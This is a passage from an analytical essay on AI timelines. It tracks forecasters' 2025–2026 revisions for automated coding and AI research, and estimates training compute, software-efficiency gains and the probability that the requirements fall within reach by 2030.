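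In a reply under the December announcement, one of the forecasters, evidently Kokotajlo, wrote that his own shift was more like 2027 to 2029. He told readers of the AI Futures Project that he was eager for real data on how much AI speeds up research before automating it completely, because it would test the model. Some of that data became available eleven months later.

### April and August 2026

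By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project attributes the change partly to METR's revised time horizons and to Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

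Both of Kokotajlo's changes lower the compute requirement. The table converts them into OOMs, assuming the best model has an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours, every doubling is equally hard, and effective compute grows by 1.1 OOMs a year.

| Doubling time | Required 80% horizon | Effective compute beyond the best model of early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 work-years | 5.7 OOMs |
| 5.5 months | 1 work-year | 4.9 OOMs |
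| 4 months | 3 work-years | 4.1 OOMs |
| 4 months | 1 work-year | 3.6 OOMs |

The shorter doubling time lowers the compute estimate by 1.6 OOMs, twice as much as the shorter horizon does. This is reassuring because METR's data support the doubling time, whereas the required horizon is a judgement that one impressive model can do little to settle. Kokotajlo expects each doubling to be easier than the last, so his totals would be lower than these.

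The group also compared its scenario's numerical predictions with events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July they had raised the estimate to about 75%. The estimate depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75% to 84%.

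In August the group added coding uplift and revenue as ways to set the requirement, because people disagreed so much about which time horizon was long enough and how the trend would curve. Kokotajlo's median moved to November 2027, while Lifland's moved only to January 2030.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also describes a correction in the opposite direction. The model had assumed that AI was not yet speeding up progress. AI already helps somewhat, so effective compute is growing faster than the model assumed, and each observed doubling of the horizon takes more of it. If effective compute grows by 1.3 OOMs a year instead of 1.1, a four-month doubling takes 0.43 OOMs instead of 0.37, which raises the estimated requirement.

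Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that companies go as fast as technically feasible. Before that, the group's published materials implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, although some members had assumed none. Medians from before and after August are therefore not strictly comparable.

### The November revision

METR's report on Anthropic, published on November 5, supplied the data that Kokotajlo had wanted. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if companies do not deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given a 50% chance of one before 2029.

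The group calculated from METR's estimates that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. It then ran the existing AI Futures Model with the usual range for every input and kept only the simulations in which AI's contribution in November 2026 matched this estimate. The dates in those simulations form the new forecast, which has a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Keeping only simulations that also show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026 gives a later date, because growth in them is slower.

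The group also made simpler extrapolations, most of which ignore any further speed-up from AI.

| Method | Predicted date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
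| Labour uplift reported by Anthropic's staff | Mid-2028 |

In the median surviving simulation, AI had the research taste of a typical researcher at the leading company by September 2026. This seems to conflict with METR's finding that AI could not yet contribute much to the most important parts of model training without human direction. If the simulations overestimate AI's research taste, the February 2027 estimate is too early.

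A more serious weakness of the filter is that it can't correct an error that all the simulations share. Even the August forecast with the fastest progress gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November, so the filter keeps only the few simulations in which several inputs happened to take extreme values. An observation that unlikely is also evidence that the model itself is wrong. If someone had been 90% confident in the August model and had given 10% to a rival that made such an acceleration ten times as likely, the two would be about equally credible after the observation.

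The group accepts that the model was wrong and has looked for the fault in both its inputs and its structure. One of the main possible faults it has identified concerns coding by AI that is close to the Automated Coder level. The group also infers that each additional point on the capabilities index has recently multiplied uplift by more than the previous point did. It calls the analysis highly preliminary and reaches no firm conclusion. Until it finds the fault, the February date is best read as the output of a model that its developers no longer trust in this respect.

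The figure of 1.7 is also uncertain. There is far less public evidence for it than for the faster rise in benchmark scores, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update.

If the 1.7 figure is right, the December 2025 revision moved the forecast in the wrong direction. The group adjusted its model to reproduce the AI 2027 story, and in that version AI's contribution doesn't reach 1.7 until about April 2027, five months later than METR's estimates imply. The cruder 2025 model was closer on this point, which the group had set out to improve. On most other measures, though, progress in August was still at only 70% to 90% of the story's pace.

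The new dates also imply a much lower compute requirement. If effective compute grows at 1.7 times the usual 1.1 OOMs a year, or about 1.9 OOMs a year, a Superhuman AI Researcher in July 2027 would need only about 1.3 OOMs more effective compute than the best model of November 2026. In August, the simple uplift method gave an estimate of about 2 OOMs more than that month's best model for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone.

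### The revisions side by side

| Date | Author | Milestone | Requirement or median date | Main cause of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP (medium horizon), about 2050 | First estimate |
| 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI, with automated AI research now enough | About 2040 | New milestone |
| 2023 | Davidson | All cognitive tasks | 10³⁶ FLOP, 2043 | New milestone and structure |
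| 2025 | Epoch AI (GATE) | All tasks | 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, 2034 | Restated base year, new structure |
| 2025 | Crox, with Davidson's model | All cognitive tasks | 2 × 10³² FLOP, about 2030 | New evidence |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Superhuman coder | 2027 to 2028 (model) | New structure, using time horizons |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | New structure |
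| April 2026 | AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | New evidence |
| August 2026 | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo November 2027, Lifland January 2030 | New structure, using uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | New evidence |

The FLOP figures refer to 2020 algorithms, except GATE's, which refers to 2025 algorithms.

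### Convergence or the latest data

Compute estimates for the Automated Coder have moved closer together. The April settings put the Automated Coder 3.6 OOMs beyond the best model of early 2026 if every doubling is equally hard, and about 2.4 OOMs beyond it if each doubling is 10% easier than the last. Effective compute grew by roughly half an OOM over the next six months, which leaves a gap of 1.9 to 3.1 OOMs. The uplift method, which uses different data, gave 2.0 OOMs in August, though Kokotajlo chose the inputs for both methods.

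The forecasters' medians converged suddenly. At the start of 2026, in April and in August, Lifland's median was two years or slightly more later than Kokotajlo's. More data on time horizons, two new methods and a rebuilt model had changed both forecasts without settling the disagreement. Then a single report brought both medians to 2027. The most important number in that report was METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration, so another report could easily make their forecasts diverge again.

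Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but worries that some are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and would not be shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements about their own progress should have prompted much of the revision months earlier. He also notes that forecasts that extrapolate an acceleration will jump with each new measurement, because small changes in the estimated acceleration can move the predicted date a great deal.

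Most of the jumps have been towards earlier dates, which suggests that forecasters adjusted too little each time, since noise would produce jumps in both directions. Cotra suspected in 2022 that she had adjusted too little, because a large revision makes one's earlier view look unreasonable. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The overestimates came mostly from leaders of AI companies and were small. The main exception to the trend towards earlier dates is the AI Futures Project's move to later dates in December 2025, which events have since reversed.

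Some evidence from inside the companies points the other way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own work. At 80% success, the horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in AI 2027 are more than 110 times as long as either company's figure. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the projected horizons did.

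A factor of 33 is five doublings, which would take about 1.8 OOMs of effective compute at the recent rate. Adding all 1.8 OOMs to the requirement would overcorrect, because Kokotajlo's threshold of a work-year already allows for benchmark tasks being easier than real ones. The slow growth is a more serious problem. If the horizon on real work grows more slowly than the horizon on benchmarks, the threshold has to keep rising, and cutting it from three years to one in April was a change in the wrong direction.

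## How much effective compute could be reached by 2030

Predicting when AI research could be automated requires comparing the compute needed with the effective compute companies can supply. Effective compute is the training compute of their largest run, C, multiplied by their software efficiency, S. Companies now keep C mostly secret, and estimates of the annual gain in S range from 2-fold to 60-fold, depending on how researchers measure it.

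### The largest training runs so far

Training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips over 72 days. Meta was unusually open about this run. For most later models, outsiders have had to infer the amount of compute from data centres and prices. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI calculated that the compute used in the largest runs had been growing 4.6-fold a year and expected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

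In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He wrote that public estimates had usually been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that many recent gains came from better algorithms, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also confirmed that the totals include reinforcement learning (RL), according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

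The most likely exceptions are Anthropic's largest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Before the disclosure, a commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* thought Mythos might be the first model big enough to make full use of 10²⁷ FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes, had put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and now thinks several stayed under 10²⁶. He uses 3 × 10²⁶ as a possible figure for Fable 5. He guesses that the larger model Anthropic will start training in January 2027 will use 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a quarter of his earlier forecast.

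The AI 2027 scenario assumed far bigger runs. Dean (2025) worked them out in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario.

| Run ends | Training compute in AI 2027 (FLOP) | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 10²⁷ | Grok-3, above 10²⁶ |
| February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ | Most Claude models of 2026, below 10²⁶ |
| March 2027 | 2 × 10²⁸ | Anthropic's next large model, perhaps 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| December 2027 | 2 × 10²⁸ more, in two steps | None yet |

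Dean's forecast of how many chips a company would have was much better. He expected the leading company to use, on average, the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. The average of those two figures is close to his forecast.

The forecast overestimated the share of that compute that goes into a single model. Dean assumed training runs take 40% of a company's compute. Anthropic probably had at least 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At a realistic 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, that is 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use only about 2% of it. Most of the rest presumably goes to experiments, generating training data and serving customers.

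The 2% may understate the compute that went into each model. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from the larger Mythos 5, in which case the count for Opus 4.8 would leave out the compute used to train Mythos 5. But the disclosure supports the round figure of 10²⁶ FLOP for the best model of early 2026, which the time-horizon and uplift estimates of the requirement depend on. If that model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, those estimates are about half an order of magnitude (OOM) too high.

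### Limits on a training run in 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each constraint it considered would allow, assuming that runs last between two and nine months.

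| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 4 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in passing data between chips | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

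Power is the tightest limit. Training Llama 3.1 took 27 megawatts, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 would double that, and runs would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would take about 200 times Llama 3.1's power, or 6 gigawatts.

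Epoch AI expected US data centre capacity to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW, with 60 GW going to uses other than AI. If the best-supplied company got a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one training run, that run would have 8 GW.

Companies have since built faster than this allowed for. OpenAI had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which also cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each reach 5 or 6 GW by the end of 2026. OpenAI plans internally to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

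Only part of this power is available for training. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* found that AI's power use was split about equally between training, experiments and running models for users. If OpenAI had 12 GW at the end of 2027, a third of it would give training 4 GW, about 150 times the power used to train Llama 3.1. With chips 2.4 times as efficient as Llama 3.1's, 8-bit numbers and a 100-day run, that would be enough for about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in early 2028. Power therefore looks unlikely to keep a determined company much below Epoch AI's figure for 2030.

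#### Money and the supply of chips

Epoch AI's 2025 projection starts from what a company spends on its largest cluster of chips. An H100 cost somewhere around $34,000 in mid-2023 with its share of servers and networking, and computing power per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. By the start of 2030, the same computing power would cost about $6,200. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest cluster costs $200 billion and a run lasts about 184 days, or 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds:

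$200 billion / $6,200 ≈ 32 million H100-equivalents

32 million × 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP

This is close to the 2024 estimate. The same calculation gives about 4 × 10²⁸ for Epoch AI's conservative scenario of $30 billion, in which AI progress disappoints investors. It gives about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for the aggressive scenario of a $1 trillion cluster, but Epoch AI thinks the power supply could probably not support it.

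*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, and this spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

The supply of chips will probably slow growth later in the decade. Anthropic and OpenAI have grown their compute faster than the industry because they started with a small share of the world's AI chips, and together they held 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that they can grow only as fast as chip production. To keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would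 have to more than double its spending every year, starting from roughly $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

The computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. OpenAI's projection, which Whitfill and colleagues used to forecast delays, shows compute growth slowing from about 2028.

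#### How long a run lasts

Training for longer gets more compute from the same chips, but when software is improving and chip stocks are growing quickly, waiting and then training for less time can yield more effective compute. For example, a company could train for nine months, or wait six months and then train for three. With a given set of chips, the nine-month run gets three times as much compute as a three-month run. But if software improves fivefold a year and the company's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, waiting six months gives it methods 2.2 times as efficient and 1.6 times as many chips. Its three-month run then has 3.5 times the effective compute it would have had at the outset, which is more than the nine-month run, and both finish on the same day. Epoch AI expects run lengths to grow only slowly from about 100 days and to level off at nine months at most.

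#### A range for training compute

OpenAI's chips give another way to estimate C. Its stock of 1.7 million H100-equivalents was on course to grow about fourfold in 2026. Its plans for 2027 imply about 2.5 times as much power and, with better chips, 3.3 times as much computing power. If it then grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with world chip sales, it will have about 140 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2030:

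1.7 million × 4 × 3.3 × 2.5 × 2.5 ≈ 140 million

These would do 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, so the size of the training run depends on the share the company uses.

| Share of the company's chips in one 100-day run | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 2%, as for a Claude model of 2026 | 10²⁸ |
| 8% | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| 20% | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| 50% | 3 × 10²⁹ |

The low end also matches a projection from Nesov's guess. If a run uses 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in mid-2027 and training compute then grows 2.5-fold a year, runs would reach about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by 2030. The high end matches the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which says that fivefold growth a year until 2030 would multiply the compute used in the largest runs by about 3,000. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, that gives 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

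The middle value of 5 × 10²⁸ is a judgement, set at a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates is feasible. Companies have recently chosen training runs much smaller than their chips would allow, and they may continue to do so if experiments and RL are a better use of compute. But a company that believed one large run would automate its research could decide to use half its chips for that run.

### How fast software improves

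Published rates of software progress differ more than projections of training compute do.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9-fold | Public pretraining recipes, in very small runs |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.8-fold | Pretraining compute for a fixed score, 2012 to 2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | Growth in time horizons that compute doesn't explain |
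| Kwa | 5-fold | Assumed rate for all training in early 2026 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | Ability at a given amount of training compute |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 7-fold or more | Pretraining and post-training combined |
| Ho and colleagues, direct method | 10-fold (range 2 to 400) | Least compute that matches an existing score |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different parts of training. The first two rows count only pretraining. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements after pretraining gave a further threefold gain a year. Including that gain, effective compute was growing more than 30-fold a year, with larger runs contributing a factor of about 4.5.

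Another part depends on whether the capability already exists. Matching an existing model is easier than building the first one, because developers can train on the older model's outputs and know that the goal is achievable. Ho and colleagues' direct method tracks the least training compute that reaches a given score, but they consider the result unreliable because few models set the record at each level. A similar calculation for models released between 2023 and 2025 suggests that this minimum fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the levels.

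Two models from Alibaba show how quickly training can become more efficient. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it generates many more tokens and takes more compute to run, even though it is smaller. The comparison therefore counts a shift from training to run-time compute as a gain in training efficiency.

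The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models, partly because of cheaper chips and competition between sellers. After allowing for both, a gain of about threefold a year remains.

The S used in the comparison with the requirement should cover all of training, be measured in FLOP, and apply to a capability that no model has yet reached. This rules out the pretraining-only and catch-up rates. The remaining estimates centre on about fivefold or sixfold a year. Catch-up rates are instead relevant to how soon other companies could copy the first automated researcher.

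Kaplan's disclosure suggests that software progress may now be faster, at least at Anthropic. If the company's effective compute grew by the usual 1.1 OOMs in a year while its training runs stayed the same size, software must have improved about 13-fold. This is probably too high for the whole frontier, because some of those models may have learned from larger ones, and Mythos 5 and Fable 5 probably took more compute than earlier models.

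### Whether past gains apply to harder tasks

Researchers measured all these rates on capabilities that models had already reached. The 2030 comparison assumes that the rates also hold for a model that can do research nobody has yet automated.

Much of the measured software progress may be a by-product of larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and DeepMind's 2022 finding that developers should use more training text for each weight. Both help more as runs grow, and training compute was growing about fourfold a year at the time. If this estimate is right, software progress depends on the growth of compute and will slow when that growth slows.

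Whitfill and colleagues' equation for software progress also leads to the same conclusion, because in the long run it makes the growth rate of S proportional to that of experiment compute. If experiment compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, its logarithmic growth rate would be about a third lower, and a fivefold yearly gain in software would fall to about threefold.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient in one of 10²⁵ FLOP. A researcher who compares the new design with the old one only at the larger scale would attribute the full factor of four to software, although a company that had stayed at the smaller scale would have gained almost nothing. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress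 every few months, so their runs grow only a little between measurements. If so, this error would be small in their internal figures, but it could be large in estimates that span a decade.

The same effect raises effective compute if training runs keep growing. A method that companies test today in runs of 10²⁷ FLOP could be worth more in a run of 5 × 10²⁸, so today's measurements would understate its value in 2030. The error is largest when a forecast takes a rate of algorithmic progress measured while runs were growing quickly and applies it to a period in which they hardly grow.

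Some software progress is also counted as growth in C. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that as chips get faster and clusters larger, engineers have to work hard to keep the chips busy. If they succeed, the chips run at the same fraction of their top speed as before, and an outside observer records more compute and no gain in software. The projections of C above assume that this work continues, since they hold that fraction constant.

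A single S for every ability probably also overstates progress on the abilities that are hardest to train, such as research taste.

### The range in early-2026 algorithms

The figures below are for a training run that finishes around the start of 2030. Software efficiency is set to 1 in January 2026, which gives software four years to improve. The estimates of required compute based on time horizons and on Kwa's model use the same base, so they can be compared directly with these figures.

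| | Training compute (FLOP) | Software gain per year | Software gain over four years | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10²⁸ | 3-fold | 3⁴ = 81 | 8 × 10²⁹ |
| Central | 5 × 10²⁸ | 5-fold | 5⁴ = 625 | 3 × 10³¹ |
| High | 3 × 10²⁹ | 10-fold | 10⁴ = 10,000 | 3 × 10³³ |

These figures are 3.9, 5.5 and 7.5 OOMs above the best model of early 2026, if that model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Measured relative to the algorithms of December 2026, each figure shrinks by about one year's software gain, to roughly 3 × 10²⁹, 6 × 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³². A run that finished at the end of 2030 would have about one more OOM in the central case, because chips and software would both have another year to improve.

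Other growth rates, applied to the same starting model, give figures inside this range or just above it.

- Kwa's 1.1 OOMs a year gives 2.5 × 10³⁰.
- The 30-fold a year in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives 8 × 10³¹.
- The pace that Lifland and colleagues estimated for November 2026, about 1.9 OOMs a year, would give 4 × 10³³ if it held for all four years.

Software accounts for more of the uncertainty than chips do. Its range spans a factor of more than 100, compared with 30 for training compute. The low row combines the low ends of both ranges, and the high row combines the high ends. Both landing at the same end would be unlikely if they were independent, but software progress depends on experiment compute, so a shortage of chips would probably hold back both.

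Effective compute could exceed the high figure. Tenfold a year for four years matches the default limit on total software gains in GATE, Epoch AI's economic model, but nobody has shown that such a limit exists. If AI takes over most algorithm research before 2030, software could improve faster than in any row of the table. McCandlish expects something like this and says progress may speed up as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow.

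### Deliberate slowdowns

The range assumes companies train as fast as they can. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

If all of the company's AI research had stopped for those six weeks, the effective compute of its 2030 run would be about 0.16 OOMs (1.4 times) lower at the central rates. The actual effect is far smaller, because the chips can still run experiments and the researchers keep improving their methods, so the later run starts with better software. The AI Futures Project modeled the delay in December 2026 and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. At the central rates, three days of progress adds less than 3% to effective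 compute, which is negligible compared with a range of more than three OOMs.

In the central case, effective compute grows by about 1.4 OOMs a year, so lowering the 2030 figure by one OOM would take a complete pause of about nine months. Every leading company would have to take part, or a competitor would do the largest run. Companies would have to stop their experiments as well as their large runs, because software contributes about half of the growth.

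Governments could instead limit the size of training runs. If an international agreement capped every run at 10²⁷ FLOP from 2027 onwards but did not restrict research, the central software gain would bring the largest run in 2030 to 10²⁷ × 625 ≈ 6 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP. That is a fiftieth of the central figure but only slightly below the low one. Small runs are also easier to hide. backslashN sees Kaplan's disclosure as bad news for proposals that rely on monitoring large clusters, because it suggests that clusters too small to monitor could soon train dangerous models.

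According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026, after earlier supporting a Californian law with a threshold of 10²⁶. McCandlish argues that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone would miss some capable models, and that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Such a threshold decides which models are regulated without capping their size, so by itself it would hardly change the 2030 range.

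Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would not cross an agreed limit on pretraining loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This would restrict C and S together, since a company can lower its loss with more compute or better methods. Companies would find it harder to get around this limit than a cap on FLOP by improving their pretraining software, but they could still use more RL.

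Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for growth to fall below the trend, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy. The $30 billion cluster in Epoch AI's conservative scenario represents such a case. A training run on it would use about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, only slightly less than the central figure for training compute, because companies now use so little of their compute for any one model. A loss of investment would probably reduce effective compute more by slowing software progress, since companies would have fewer chips for experiments.

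## How likely the requirement is to fall within reach by 2030

The largest training run of 2030 might reach about 3 × 10³¹ effective FLOP, measured with early-2026 algorithms. Most published requirements assume 2020 algorithms, so they must be restated in terms of early-2026 algorithms before they can be compared with that figure.

### Old requirements with new algorithms

Davidson's median requirement for all cognitive tasks is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He also ran his model with 10³¹ FLOP, which is also the median of Cotra's short-horizon anchor, and Kokotajlo ran it with 3 × 10²⁹. The table divides each figure by the software gains since 2020, at two rates of software progress, to show how much physical compute would be needed with later algorithms.

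| Requirement, 2020 algorithms | Early-2026 algorithms, 3-fold a year | 2030 algorithms, 3-fold a year | Early-2026 algorithms, 6-fold a year | 2030 algorithms, 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ | 1.4 × 10³³ | 1.7 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10³¹ | 1.7 × 10²⁸ |
| 10³¹ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 3 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²¹ |

These figures already include software progress, so they should be compared with physical training compute. The best model of early 2026 used about 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest models since have used perhaps 3 × 10²⁶. A training run in 2030 would use 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

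By 2030, any run in that range would exceed the two lower requirements at least 50-fold at either rate of software progress. Whether a run meets Davidson's requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP depends on the rate. A run at the central estimate of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be three times as large as necessary if software improves sixfold a year, but about 340 times too small if it improves threefold.

If software improved sixfold a year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2026 was already 16 times as large as Kokotajlo's estimate requires, yet no AI can do every cognitive task. Either his requirement is too low or the sixfold rate doesn't apply to the abilities that AI still lacks. Two other cells of the table are close to the same problem. The largest models of 2026 may already match the 10³¹ FLOP requirement at the sixfold rate, and the next generation of large runs should pass the 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP requirement even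 at the threefold rate.

This evidence rules out some combinations of the requirement and the rate of software progress, though it can't determine either one separately. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 was not enough, the requirement with 2020 algorithms must be above 10²⁶ × g⁶, where g is the yearly software gain. That is 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP if the gain is threefold a year and 5 × 10³⁰ if it is sixfold. Forecasters who assume faster software progress must therefore also assume a higher minimum requirement, which offsets part of their reason for expecting automation sooner.

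Restating a requirement over ten years also magnifies any error in the assumed rate of progress. The difference between threefold and sixfold progress a year is three orders of magnitude (OOMs) over ten years but only 1.2 over four. Davidson points out that part of the gain may also depend on the size of the run, so the average rate over a decade may not apply to a run a thousand times larger. Estimates that start from the models of January 2026 avoid most of these problems, and the rest of the comparison uses them.

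### From two uncertain numbers to a probability

Measure both sides in OOMs above the best model of January 2026. Call the median requirement R and the median effective compute of the largest run in 2030 the reach. If the uncertainty on each side follows a bell curve, and the two errors are independent, the chance that the requirement lies below the reach is

P = Φ((reach − R) / √(σ_R² + σ_reach²))

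σ_R and σ_reach are the standard deviations of the two estimates. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. The formula compares the gap between the medians with the combined uncertainty.

The low, central and high cases for 2030 were 3.9, 5.5 and 7.5 OOMs. Their average is 5.6, and a normal distribution centred there with a standard deviation of 1 OOM puts about 93% of its probability between the low and high cases. The requirement is less certain, and a standard deviation of 2 OOMs gives a two-thirds chance that it lies within a factor of 100 of its median.

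With Kwa's middle values, 99% automation of AI research requires 6.2 OOMs. The gap is 5.6 − 6.2 = −0.6 and the combined uncertainty is √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24, so the chance of reaching the requirement by 2030 is Φ(−0.27), or about 39%. With a median requirement of 4.5 OOMs, the gap is 1.1 and the chance is about 69%. The time-horizon method gives a requirement close to 4.5 OOMs for a work-year if every doubling takes 0.6 OOMs.

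The next table adds a lower median from the uplift method and a higher one from Davidson. The uplift method's median for an Automated Coder is 2.0 OOMs counted from August 2026, or about 2.7 OOMs counted from January 2026. Davidson's median of 10³⁶ FLOP is equivalent to 7.1 OOMs if software has improved threefold a year since 2020.

| Median requirement (OOMs above January 2026) | Chance if σ_R = 1 | Chance if σ_R = 2 | Chance if σ_R = 3 |
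|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 (Automated Coder, uplift method) | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| 4.5 (work-year horizon, slow doublings) | 78% | 69% | 64% |
| 6.2 (99% of research tasks, Kwa) | 34% | 39% | 42% |
| 7.1 (all cognitive tasks, Davidson) | 14% | 25% | 32% |

More uncertainty about the requirement moves every probability towards 50%. It should make forecasters less pessimistic if they expect the requirement to be out of reach, and less optimistic if they expect it to be within reach. Changing the median (going down a column) affects the result more than changing the uncertainty (going across a row).

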